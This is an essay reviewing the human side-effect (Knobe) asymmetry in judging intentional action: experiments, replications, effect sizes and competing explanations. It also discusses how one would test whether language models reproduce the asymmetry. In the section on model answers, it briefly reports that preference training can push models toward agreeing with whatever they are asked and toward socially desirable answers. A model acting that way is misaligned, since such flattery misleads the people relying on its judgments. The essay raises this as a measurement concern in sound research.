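# Whether language models reproduce the human asymmetry in judging side effects intentional

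## Doing something intentionally, and the chairman experiment

When someone pursuing one aim knowingly causes harm as a side effect, people tend to say that the person caused the harm intentionally. When the side effect is a benefit, people tend to say that the person did not cause it intentionally, even if the person foresaw it just as clearly and cared about it just as little. Philosophers and psychologists call this asymmetry the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect, after Joshua Knobe, who published the first experiments on it in 2003. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe it as the most prominent topic in experimental work on intentional action. Experimental philosophy tests philosophers' assumptions with scientific methods, most often questionnaires about short stories.

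Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing, so they may have picked up the asymmetry. This possibility matters more as people ask them to assess conduct, because calling a bad act intentional usually makes it look worse.

### Aiming, foreseeing, not caring

*Two Faces of Intention* (Michael Bratman, 1984), a paper on how intending something relates to doing it intentionally, describes a runner who enters a marathon knowing that the race will wear down her shoes. Her aim is to run the marathon. She also intends whatever she plans as a means to it, such as reaching the track by nine, and this shows in how she works out a way to get there in time. She doesn't plan how to wear down her shoes. She foresees the wear but doesn't aim at it, so it is a side effect, meaning an outcome of the action that was not her goal in acting.

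Whether someone cares about a side effect is separate from whether they foresee it or are trying to cause it. Two runners may both foresee the same wear on their shoes, and neither is trying to cause it, but one may regret the damage because the shoes are a family heirloom while the other does not care.

Bratman thought the runner might well have worn down her shoes intentionally, although she never intended to. He found this clearest where she notices the wear as she runs and cares about the shoes, and he left open whether an indifferent runner would also wear them down intentionally. Alfred Mele, another philosopher of action, held in 2001 that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, but he withdrew this view after reading a draft of Knobe's paper. The idea that someone can foresee an important side effect without intending it is central to everyday thinking about action.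 Rozeboom points out, however, that two plausible claims about deliberation together imply that a fully rational agent who weighs such an effect and goes ahead has decided to bring it about.

Despite these disagreements, philosophers mostly assumed that whether someone acted intentionally depends on that person's state of mind, not on the moral value of the action. Cova calls this the "frame-of-mind condition". Sytsma and colleagues describe it as the idea that the ordinary concept of intentional action is purely descriptive. On this traditional view, the valence of a side effect, meaning whether people see it as good or bad, should not change their judgment as long as the agent's beliefs, aims and cares stay the same. People could call both a good and a bad side effect intentional, or neither, and still conform to the view.

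Bratman's paper already contained a hint of a problem. He argued that we classify actions as intentional or unintentional partly to identify what we may hold people responsible for. He supported this by quoting the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that we cannot escape responsibility for foreseen "bad consequences" by pleading that we did not desire them. Sidgwick's remark does not extend to good consequences.

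### The chairman and the lieutenant

Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle had earlier reported that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to produce it. Knobe came to think that conclusion was too hasty. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) tested it on 78 people in a Manhattan park, randomly assigning each to read one of two short stories.

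In the harm condition, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't "care at all about harming the environment" and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers as predicted. In the help condition, "help" replaces "harm", the vice-president says "and" instead of "but", and the environment benefits as predicted. In both versions, the chairman aims for profit, foresees the side effect and says he doesn't care about it.

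Readers of the harm story then rated how much blame the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and said whether he had intentionally harmed the environment. Readers of the help story rated how much praise he deserved and said whether he had intentionally helped it. In the harm group, 82% said he had acted intentionally, compared with 23% in the help group.

The result of the chairman story might depend on what people think of corporations, so Knobe ran a second study in the same park, with 42 people and a military story. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of Thompson Hill. In the harm version, the sergeant objects that this will move the men into the enemy's line of fire and that some will surely die. The lieutenant answers that he knows this and cares only about taking the hill. The squad goes up and some of the soldiers are killed. In the help version, the order moves the men out of the line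 of fire and saves them, but the lieutenant again cares only about taking the hill. In the study, 77% said that he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, compared with 30% who said that he intentionally took them out of it.

When Knobe pooled the ratings from the two studies, blame averaged 4.8 in the harm condition and praise averaged 1.4 in the help condition. The more blame or praise people gave, the more likely they were to say that the agent had acted intentionally, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggested that people's readiness to blame and reluctance to praise may explain why they were more likely to call the harm intentional than the help.

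The correlation is weaker support for that suggestion than it looks, because it was calculated across both conditions, and the harm stories drew both more blame and more answers of "intentionally". A correlation would therefore appear even if, among readers of the same story, those who blamed the most were no more likely to call the act intentional than those who blamed the least. The correlation is also consistent with the judgment of intention driving blame, rather than blame driving the judgment of intention.

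The design is also limited because each person read only one story. The experiment therefore shows a difference between groups, but cannot show that any individual would have given both answers. Almost a fifth of those who read about the harmful program said the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally, and nearly a quarter of those who read about the helpful one said he had helped it intentionally. The asymmetry is a difference in how often people judge the side effect intentional, and much larger replications have since confirmed it.

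### Reading the size of the effect

The simplest measure of the chairman result is the gap between 82% and 23%, which is 59 percentage points. Researchers also use the odds ratio. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who do not. In the harm condition, the odds of "intentionally" were 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6. In the help condition, they were 0.23 / 0.77, or about 0.30. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 15. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no asymmetry.

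| Story | "Intentionally", harm | "Intentionally", help | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman (78 people) | 82% | 23% | 59 points | about 15 |
| Lieutenant (42 people) | 77% | 30% | 47 points | about 8 |

People were about three and a half times as likely to say "intentionally" about the harmful side effect as about the helpful one (82% divided by 23%), even though the odds ratio was 15. The same odds ratio can also correspond to a much smaller gap in percentage points. If 68% of people had called the helpful side effect intentional, an odds ratio of 15 would require 97% for the harmful one, a gap of 29 points instead of 59.

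Both studies were small, so the estimates are rough. Knobe printed percentages without counts, but 32 of 39 people in the harm condition and 9 of 39 in the help condition reproduce his percentages and his test statistic. With those counts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 5 to about 46. The same calculation for the lieutenant, using 17 of 22 and 6 of 20, gives roughly 2 to 32. The two intervals overlap heavily, so there is no good reason to think the effect was stronger for the chairman than for the lieutenant.

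Many studies ask for a rating instead of a yes or no, often on a scale from 1 to 7. The asymmetry score is then the mean intentionality rating in the harm condition minus the mean in the help condition, so averages of 5.5 and 2.5 would give a score of 3. To compare studies that use different scales, psychologists divide this difference by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, to get Cohen's d. Yes-or-no answers need a conversion first. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a large replication project, reports Knobe's chairman result as a d of 1.45.

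That is large for psychology. Klein and colleagues report a d of 1.08 for a well-known experiment on framing, in which 68% of one group and 29% of another said they would travel twenty minutes to save five dollars. The groups differed in which of two purchases was discounted. When the project repeated that experiment, 49% and 32% said they would travel, which gives an odds ratio of about 2 and a d of 0.40.

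### What a language model's answer is

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

In pretraining, the first stage of development, such a model practises predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most of the text comes from the web. For example, 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published training set of three trillion tokens, comes from a public archive of web pages (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Developers also add books, computer code, academic papers and Wikipedia. The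 chairman story has circulated in academic papers for more than twenty years, so a current model's training text very probably includes it, along with the usual answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a human-looking answer harder to interpret.

This stage produces a pretrained model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Given the chairman story and a question, it may answer, or it may add a second question as if continuing a questionnaire. Developers therefore train it further. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls everything after pretraining "posttraining" and describes it as using additional data to draw out behaviour such as following instructions. Posttraining usually includes rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The result is a fine-tuned model, the kind that most people use. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin,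 2025), preference training can push models towards agreeing with whatever they are asked and towards socially desirable answers. A fine-tuned model's answer about the chairman could thus come from the pretraining text, the raters' preferences, or both.

The program can introduce randomness when it picks a token. It can always pick the most probable one, or it can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much sampling favours the most probable token. The program divides every score by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens, in which the most probable token has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. At a temperature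 of zero, programs generally pick the most probable token every time.

A model's percentage of "yes" answers depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that human answers don't have, which complicates comparison with Knobe's percentages. If a model must answer the chairman question with a single "yes" or "no" and gives "yes" a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1, about 64% of many samples will be "yes". The same model would answer "yes" about 76% of the time at 0.5 and 100% of the time at zero. Odds ratios are even more sensitive, because halving the temperature squares them. A model with Knobe's odds ratio of 15 at a temperature of 1 would have one of 225 at 0.5.

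There is also no natural choice of temperature. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of how well models reproduce survey answers, found that at low temperatures the replies to several questions collapsed onto a single option. Higher temperatures restored some variation among answers to the same question but also produced more invalid replies. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which adds more randomness because a different word early on can lead to a different verdict.

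Repeated samples from one model also shouldn't be treated as answers from separate people. The 39 readers of Knobe's harm story had different upbringings and opinions, while a thousand answers from one model all come from the same weights and training. Lin gives the example of a researcher who makes a statistical error by analysing 1,000 answers from a model as though they came from 1,000 participants. For a result of 82%, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way with 39 people and about 2.4 with 1,000 samples. But the narrower margin describes only how precisely the researcher has measured one model's tendency, with one wording and one temperature. It doesn't show how other models would answer, or how the same model would respond to a reworded story.

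Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling the options of a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to count independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than replies. Because Cohen's d divides by the spread of the answers, a trivial difference can produce an enormous d when a model repeats itself almost word for word. Lin gives the example of a statistically significant shift in moral ratings where all the answers lie within 0.3 points of one another on a 7-point scale. For models, the asymmetry score in scale points is therefore often a safer measure than d.

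### A question of fact and a question of norm

The factual question is whether language models, given stories like the chairman's, call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones. If they do, we can also ask how they came to do so and whether their reasons resemble ours. There is also the normative question of whether an AI system should judge this way when it assesses conduct, including its own.

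Even if a model matches people's judgments, those judgments may not be correct. Knobe likewise declined to treat ordinary language as "a court of final appeal", and allowed that side effects might be unintentional whatever most people call them. A model that matched the park-goers exactly might have learned a sound concept or copied a common mistake. To tell which, one has to know why people answer as they do.

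## How large and how widespread the human asymmetry is

Knobe's two experiments had a total of only 120 participants, all recruited in the same park. Much larger studies have since repeated the chairman experiment and found an even stronger asymmetry. The asymmetry also appears with many other stories, although its size varies, and some people always answer against the pattern.

### Repeating the chairman experiment

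*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tried to replicate 28 published findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Other researchers reviewed each procedure before data collection began, and each replication used about half of the project's 125 samples. Only 15 of the 28 replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.60 in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

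The chairman experiment was one of only seven replications with a larger effect than the original. The replication gave a d of 1.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.70 to 1.80, compared with 1.45 for Knobe's original. If the ratings in both conditions followed bell curves with the same spread, a d of 1.75 would mean that a random reader of the harm story gave a higher intentionality rating than a random reader of the help story about 89% of the time.

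Across all 28 findings, Klein and colleagues also saw little difference in effects between Western, industrialised, rich societies and others. The variation they did see was mostly among the findings with the largest effects, so the strength of the asymmetry may well differ somewhat between countries.

In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2021), Cova and colleagues repeated 40 studies and got the original result in about 70% of them, including Knobe's chairman experiment.

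Most studies of the chairman story have used people who were easy to recruit, such as students or people in a park. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put a slightly shortened German version into the 2023 round of a household survey that recruits people at random from the German population. Among the 2,295 people they analysed, 90.5% of the 1,152 who read the harm story said the chairman had acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% of the 1,143 who read the help story.

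That is a gap of 83 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 81 to 85. The odds ratio is about 116, with a confidence interval of roughly 87 to 156, well above the interval of 5 to 46 for Knobe's experiment. None of the earlier studies that Schmidt-Petri and colleagues compared with theirs had found a higher percentage for harm, and only one, from Japan, had found a lower percentage for help. It is hard to say why the German result is so strong, because the sample, language and wording all differed from Knobe's, and about half of the earlier studies were so imprecise that their confidence intervals overlap with the German ones.

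Each German respondent read only one version, but the two percentages still set a minimum for the share of people who have the asymmetry. Suppose everyone had answered both questions, and reading one version did not affect the answer to the other. Then 90.5% would call the harm intentional and 7.5% would call the help intentional. Even if everyone in the second group were also in the first, 83% would call the harm intentional and the help unintentional. The same calculation gives a minimum of 59% for the people Knobe surveyed in a park.

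Schmidt-Petri and colleagues infer from the minority answers that no single explanation of the asymmetry can be true of everyone. Their data don't support a conclusion that strong. Up to 17% of Germans might not show the asymmetry, but we can't tell from the survey whether these people understand "intentionally" differently, misread the story or answered carelessly.

The survey provides better evidence on blame than Knobe's correlation because Schmidt-Petri and colleagues compared people who had read the same story. On a scale from 1 to 6, readers of the harm story who called the act intentional gave the chairman 5.3 for blame on average, and those who called it unintentional gave him 3.7. For praise in the help story, the averages were 3.9 and 2.3. These differences still don't show whether judging an act intentional leads people to assign more blame or praise, or the reverse.

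### Who answers differently

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues also estimated how the answers varied with each personal characteristic, holding the others constant. The table gives the differences in percentage points. A positive number in the last column means a stronger asymmetry.

| Comparison | "Intentionally", harm | "Intentionally", help | Gap between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +2.5 | −2.2 | +4.7 |
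| First-generation immigrants, compared with natives | −9.6 | +10.7 | −20.3 |
| Managers, compared with non-managers | +4.6 | −6.0 | +10.7 |
| Members of a religious community, compared with non-members | −5.3 | +1.8 | −7.1 |
| People with children under nine, compared with people without children | −1.4 | +11.6 | −13.0 |

The gender difference is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence for it is weak. The evidence is stronger for the immigrant and manager differences, which also appeared in a simpler analysis that kept only the strongest predictors. But all these results are exploratory. The researchers looked at many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

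Second-generation immigrants answered much as natives did. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues suggest that first-generation immigrants may have different moral norms or less command of German, and that both change with time in the country. More puzzlingly, managers showed a stronger asymmetry in judging intention, yet they blamed and praised the chairman about as much as other people did. If the asymmetry came simply from how much people blame, managers should have blamed him more.

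Personality made no detectable difference to the intentionality judgments, and personal characteristics as a whole explained very little. The story someone had read predicted their answer about as well on its own as it did combined with their personal characteristics. The predicted asymmetry was weakest among religious first-generation immigrant men with young children, but even for them the predicted rate of "intentionally" answers was 71% for harm and 43% for help. For native women in management who belonged to no religious community, the predicted rates were 97% and 1%. These predictions are rough because few respondents fit either description.

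### Beyond the chairman

Much of this research uses one story, so the result might depend on something peculiar to it. Some participants, especially psychology students and regular online survey-takers, may also have seen the story before. Two experiments with psychology students in England addressed both problems by giving each person 24 different stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. The analysis separated differences between people from differences between stories.

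The stories also changed the agent's reply. An agent who says "I don't care at all about harming the environment" may sound hostile to the environment, so these agents said they were "not able to be concerned" with the side effect. The first experiment, with 78 students, described some agents as good people and others as bad. The students rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones for both kinds of agent. They also rated harm as more intentional when the agent was bad, and help as more intentional when the agent was good.

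The second experiment, with 52 students, varied who was harmed or helped, for example disabled children or imprisoned murderers. Harmful side effects again got higher intentionality ratings overall. But the students saw more intention in harming sympathetic recipients than in harming unsympathetic ones, and more in helping unsympathetic recipients than in helping sympathetic ones. Many people would think it bad to help a murderer, so readers seem to respond to whether they think the outcome is bad, which only roughly matches whether it is called "harm" or "help".

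These experiments show that the asymmetry appears across many stories and when the same people judge both kinds of side effect. They are weaker evidence of its size in the general population, since about four in five participants were women and most were around 20 years old. Reading harm and help stories in turn may also have drawn participants' attention to the contrast.

Oda (2023) tested whether a worse outcome makes people see more intention, using the lieutenant story with a squad of ten. In three versions the lieutenant sent the men into the line of fire, and none, five or all ten died, depending on the version. In the fourth he moved them out of it and nobody died. Oda recruited 366 Japanese adults and analysed the answers of the 258 who correctly answered questions about what had happened. They rated from 0 to 8 how intentional the side effect was.

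The median rating was 7 when the men went into the line of fire and nobody died, and 8 when five or ten died. These three versions did not differ significantly, but all were rated higher than the help version, which had a median of 5. Nobody died in either the help version or the mildest harm version, so the number of deaths can't explain the difference between them. They differed in what the lieutenant expected to happen to his men. Blame, however, was lower when everyone survived.

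In the help version, the median of 5 was above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical Japanese reader leaned towards calling the rescue intentional, though less strongly than sending the men into danger. An asymmetry can therefore appear even when people call the good side effect intentional, whereas most people call it unintentional in the chairman story.

### Autistic adults and other kinds of bad outcome

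Autistic people often find it harder to work out what others think and intend, which could affect how they judge intentions in these stories. Hernández-Conde and Vicente (2025), in *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals*, compared 99 autistic with 99 non-autistic adults. Each person read either the good or the bad version of the chairman story and two new stories, mixed in with six unrelated ones. In one of the new stories, a mayor installs modern street furniture that makes the city more beautiful or uglier. In the other, a politician uses an argument that gives voters the right or wrong idea about the economy. Neither the mayor nor the politician cares about the side effect.

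| Story | Autistic: bad outcome | Autistic: good outcome | Non-autistic: bad outcome | Non-autistic: good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman (environment) | 92% | 13% | 82% | 12% |
| Politician (voters' beliefs) | 87% | 53% | 74% | 26% |
| Mayor (look of the city) | 85% | 31% | 65% | 34% |

*Share answering that the agent brought about the side effect intentionally.*

Both groups showed the asymmetry in all three stories. Among non-autistic participants, the gap shrank from 70 percentage points in the chairman's story, about the environment, to 31 in the mayor's, about the look of the city. Blame for the bad outcome fell in the same order, with 94% blaming the chairman, 83% the politician and 52% the mayor. Autistic participants separated intention from blame more sharply in the mayor's story, where 85% said he had made the city uglier intentionally but only 27% blamed him.

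Hernández-Conde and Vicente conclude that the asymmetry is stronger in autistic people, but their evidence is weak. In the chairman story the autistic group's gap was nine points larger, but with about 50 people reading each version, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 18 points either way. In the politician's story the autistic group had the smaller gap. The groups also differed in language and recruitment. The autistic participants were native English speakers paid through an online platform, while the others were volunteers from Spanish universities, mostly native Spanish speakers reading in English.

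The asymmetry was missing in some subgroups. Only 27% of non-autistic men said the mayor had intentionally made the city uglier, and 68% of autistic men said the politician had intentionally given voters the right idea. The researchers looked for these gender differences only after collecting the data, and the non-autistic group had only 32 men, split between two versions of each story. The differences may be real, but a larger study would be needed to establish them.

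People sometimes mistake a side effect for a means to an end, which is a problem for nearly all studies of this kind. Hernández-Conde and Vicente explained the difference to 39 people, then asked them to classify the outcomes in 12 stories. On average, 24% of the answers were wrong. In one story, a mayor diverts a river to make the city prettier, and a flood follows after heavy rain. Almost a quarter of the participants thought the flood was a means to some end. Someone who mistakes a side effect for a means may well call it intentional, so misreading probably explains part of the spread in human answers.

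### The failed replication in Iran

The clearest negative result comes from Rasouli Manesh (2025), *Examining the reliability of Knobe effect*, in which 416 Iranian students each read one of 16 new stories, with 26 students per story. In every story, a colonel at the front chooses a plan in order to survive, to die, to save his comrades or to kill enemies. As a side effect, either he or his comrades win a medal or lose their good name. Rasouli Manesh reports that the asymmetry did not appear in any of the stories.

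If half of a group of only 26 students say "intentionally", the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. Comparing two groups of this size would still almost always detect a gap as large as Knobe's 59 points, but it would detect a gap of 31 points, like the one for the mayor, only about six times in ten. A study with groups this small could therefore miss a weak asymmetry, but probably not one as strong as in the chairman story.

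The choice of statistical test is a more serious problem. Testing for the asymmetry means comparing the answers about bad side effects with the answers about good ones. Rasouli Manesh instead compared each set of answers with Knobe's figure for it, 82% for bad side effects and 23% for good ones. A significant result on this test means only that Iranian students gave different percentages from New Yorkers in 2003. The German survey found one of the strongest asymmetries on record, yet it would also count as a failed replication on this test. Its answers give chi-square values of about 56 for harm and 155 for help, and anything above 3.8 counts as a significant departure from Knobe's figures.

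The stories also differ from Knobe's. In half of them, the side effect falls on the colonel himself, and losing one's own reputation is different from harming someone else. A medal and a lost reputation aren't simple opposites, unlike helping and harming the environment. Rasouli Manesh attributes the result partly to Iranian culture, but none of the students read the chairman story, so the study can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the stories.

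Rasouli Manesh lists seven stories that went against expectations, and in five of them no more than half of the students called the bad side effect intentional. Three of those five concerned the colonel's own reputation. These results, along with the smaller gap in the mayor's story, suggest that people may not treat every bad side effect as they treat harm to the environment. But the study is weak evidence that the asymmetry is absent in Iran.

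### What a model would have to match

To reproduce the human pattern, a language model must at least call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones across many stories. The chairman story alone is a poor test because models may have seen it in training.

A model's gap should also be about the same size as the human one. No single human figure is the target, because the gap for a yes-or-no question about the chairman was 59 percentage points in Manhattan and 83 in Germany. A model that always answered "yes" to the harm story and "no" to the help story would have a gap of 100 points, which exaggerates the human asymmetry. A model's gap should also be smaller for the mayor than for the chairman, as it was for the non-autistic participants.

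Finally, a model would have to reproduce the minority answers. In Germany, about 10% of people who read the harm version and 8% of those who read the help version went against the majority. In Manhattan, 18% and 23% did, as did about a third of Hernández-Conde and Vicente's non-autistic participants for each version of the mayor's story. If part of this minority misread the story, a model that reads more accurately might differ from people for a good reason.

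In Oda's versions with deaths, 59% of readers chose the highest possible rating and the rest were scattered below it. A model that gave the human average every time would match the mean without reproducing any of this disagreement, so comparing only averages can miss a difference in how the answers are distributed.

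## Explanations that treat the asymmetry as a mistake or an artefact

A language model that matched all these human answers might still be reproducing a mistake. On a distortion account, people's concept of intentional action has nothing to do with morality, but their moral reactions lead them to misapply it to the chairman. Others suspect that the asymmetry is an artefact of the questionnaire, and that people answer "yes" to convey something other than a belief that the chairman acted intentionally. Cova, in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, treats these as the psychological and linguistic versions of the idea that the asymmetry reveals nothing about the concept itself.

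### Blaming first and finding the intention afterwards

The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that people often start by blaming someone, when a careful judge would first find out what that person did, knew and wanted. In his model, blame depends on how much control the person seems to have had over the behaviour, over its consequences, and over whether those consequences matched what they had in mind. A nasty attitude or a bad result provokes an immediate negative evaluation, and people then interpret the evidence about control in whatever way supports the blame they already want to assign.

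The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer used this idea to explain the chairman experiment. Readers of the harm story want to blame the chairman, and calling the harm intentional justifies blaming him. Readers of the help story have no comparable wish to praise him, so they keep the ordinary view that side effects are unintentional. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) groups Alicke's model with Knobe's because both place a moral judgment before the judgment about the person's mind. But Knobe thinks this is how the concept of intentional action properly works, while Alicke and Nadelhoffer think it is a bias.

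If the asymmetry is a bias towards blame, readers who blame the chairman more should also see more intention in what he did. This pattern appears in the German survey and in *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (Díaz, Viciana and Gomila, 2017), which found a correlation of 0.68 between blame and intentionality ratings among 61 readers of the harm story. Like the earlier correlations, this one doesn't show which judgment influences the other.

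Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, tried to separate how people ascribe intention from how they deny it. They analysed the answers of 16 people who rated how intentional the side effects were in 40 pairs of stories while in a brain scanner, then rated blame and credit after the scan. For the harm stories, they compared two chains. In one, a bad feeling about the outcome leads to blame, which leads to the judgment of intention. In the other, the feeling leads to the judgment of intention, which leads to blame. Both chains were statistically significant, but the one with blame first was stronger. This kind of analysis can't show which judgment people made first, and these participants had given all their intentionality ratings before anyone asked them about blame.

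Stories in which the asymmetry appears without a matching difference between blame and praise provide a better test, and they count against the blame account. Cova describes one by Wright and Bengson, in which a company's new program will raise profits but also decrease sales in New Jersey. The chairperson doesn't care about those sales. Most people said the chairperson decreased the sales intentionally. When the program increased the sales instead, most said the chairperson had not done so intentionally. Yet people did not assign more blame for the decrease than praise for the increase.

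*Three Ambiguities in the Knobe Effect* (McGuire, 2014) discusses an even more awkward case, from an experiment by Knobe with 41 people. An executive in Nazi Germany reorganises his company for profit. He knows that the change will violate a law that helps the state find people of certain races and send them to concentration camps, but he doesn't care about the law either way. In the other version, the change fulfils the law. When he violated the law, 81% said he did so intentionally, compared with 31% when he fulfilled it. People also rated him on a scale from −3 (heavy blame) to +3 (high praise). His average rating was −0.9 for violating the law and −1.7 for fulfilling it, a difference that was not significant. In this case, intention seems to go with breaking a rule, even a vile one, rather than with greater blame, and norm-based accounts start from this link between intention and rule-breaking.

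Wright and Bengson tried to defend the idea by replacing blame with responsibility. They proposed that people follow a rule of thumb that anyone responsible for an outcome must have brought it about intentionally. This would explain the sales story, since a chairperson can be responsible for a fall in sales without deserving blame. But Cova cites a study in which people with Asperger syndrome gave the chairman a lot of praise for helping the environment, and so presumably held him responsible, yet still showed the asymmetry. Similarly, most of Hernández-Conde and Vicente's autistic participants said that the mayor had made the city uglier intentionally, but only about a quarter blamed him. A wish to blame may well raise some people's ratings, but it doesn't explain why the asymmetry remains when blame hardly differs.

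### Whether emotion drives the judgment

Alicke distinguishes the wish to blame from anger, writing that "spontaneous evaluations are not identical to emotional reactions". Someone can decide without anger that the chairman behaved badly and then look for reasons to condemn him. Díaz and colleagues therefore separate the claim that wanting to blame biases people's judgements from the narrower claim that emotion produces this wish. The narrower claim is easier to test because, if it is true, stronger feelings should lead people to judge harm as more intentional.

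The early evidence for it was indirect. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers showed a smaller asymmetry, and extraverts, who tend to be more emotionally expressive, showed a larger one. Ngo and colleagues found neither pattern when they gave 15 new pairs of stories to 283 people over four rounds.

They then asked 386 people online about the chairman who harms the environment, the one who helps it, and a third who knows that his plan will turn a product yellow and doesn't care. People had almost no emotional reaction to the yellow product. If the strength of a reader's feelings determined the judgment, this story should have received the lowest intentionality ratings, but its ratings fell between those for harm and help. For the harm story, stronger feelings were weakly associated with higher ratings. The strongest possible reaction went with a rating about 1.2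 points higher on an 8-point scale than no reaction did. The test statistic implies that feelings accounted for less than 3% of the variation in those ratings.

Ngo and colleagues concluded that two separate mechanisms produce the asymmetry. Their main evidence comes from the scanner study, where participants also rated how each outcome made them feel and how common the agent's behaviour was. In the harm stories, people who felt worse about an outcome gave higher intentionality ratings, and how common they thought the behaviour was made no difference. In the help stories, feelings made no difference, but people gave lower ratings when they thought the behaviour was rare. Once the analysis included both factors, whether the outcome was good or bad no longer had a significant effect.

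For the help stories, Ngo and colleagues suggest that readers don't want to give credit to a chairman who helps the environment with complete indifference, so they deny that he helped intentionally. People who bring about something good usually care about it, so his indifference seems odd, and in a separate survey 76% of the people who read about him had a negative attitude towards him. On this view, both answers are distorted, with intention rated too high for harm and too low for help. The ratings also moved closer together as participants worked through the stories, falling for harm and rising for help, as one would expect if the pressures behind both distortions faded with repetition.

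The scanner study gives limited support to such a detailed theory. Ngo and colleagues reported that people with more activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, felt worse about the harmful outcomes and rated them as more intentional. But these correlations are across only 16 people, and the researchers had selected the spots in the amygdala where activity tracked the intentionality ratings, which tends to exaggerate a correlation. Díaz and colleagues add that the amygdala responds to things that aren't emotional, such as new material. They also doubt that the question about feelings measured emotion, since someone asked how harm to the environment makes them feel may answer "very negative" simply because they disapprove of it.

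Unlike Ngo and colleagues, Díaz and colleagues tried to change people's emotions. They concentrated on anger because it could have produced the usual asymmetry in two groups whose answers many had taken as proof that emotion is irrelevant: patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for emotion, and people with psychopathic traits. Both groups still get angry, often more than other people.

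In the first of three studies, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about how easily they get angry and then read one version of the chairman story. Those who angered more easily gave slightly *lower* intentionality ratings to the harm. In the second, 238 people wrote about either something that had made them extremely angry or grocery shopping, then rated both versions of the story on a 21-point scale. The median asymmetry was 16 points in the angry group and 17 in the grocery group. But most people in both groups gave the harm the highest possible rating, so anger could hardly have raised those ratings.

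The third study left more room for the ratings to change. Its 215 participants wrote about something infuriating, something very funny or their shopping, then read about agents with better motives, such as a city planner who reduces pollution but knowingly increases unemployment. The median intentionality rating was 6 out of 8 and did not differ significantly between the groups.

These are better tests than correlations, but the anger was mild and unrelated to the stories. In the second study, the median participant in the angry group reported an anger level of 1 on a scale from 0 to 8, although participants were asked only at the end. No one measured how angry people were with the chairman. The experiments therefore mainly test the effect of unrelated anger, even though the paper's subtitle says that affect does not mediate the influence of moral considerations. Díaz and colleagues accept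 that an unemotional wish to blame could still influence people's judgments.

The results of Díaz and colleagues are compatible with those of Ngo and colleagues. A person who strongly disapproves of pollution may report feeling bad about it and also see more intention in it, without the feeling causing the judgment. Reported feelings and judgments of intention would then correlate, as Ngo and colleagues found, and making people angry about something else would not change their judgments, as Díaz and colleagues found.

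Another way to look for a bias is to take away people's opportunity to correct it. Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Process model*, asked people to remember a pattern of dots while they judged side effects. They expected this cognitive load to make people rely on their first reactions, which would raise ratings for harm and lower ratings for help. They used 16 of the 80 stories that Ngo and colleagues had written, and gave each participant either harm or help stories.

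In the first experiment, with 195 people, the load lowered the average rating for help from 3.3 to about 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 7, but did not significantly change the ratings for harm. In the second, with 233 people, participants with a pattern to remember also had to answer within six seconds.

| Second experiment | Harm | Help | Asymmetry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No load, no time limit | 4.97 | 2.84 | 2.1 |
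| Simple pattern, six seconds | 5.13 | 1.71 | 3.4 |
| Complex pattern, six seconds | 5.46 | 1.89 | 3.6 |

The asymmetry grew, but again only the fall in the help ratings was significant. Zucchelli and colleagues suggest that the harm ratings were already too high to rise much further, which is not very convincing because the average without load was 5 out of 7. They also found that people answered faster about harm than about help, and took this as a sign of a quick emotional response, but people may have found the harm question easier.

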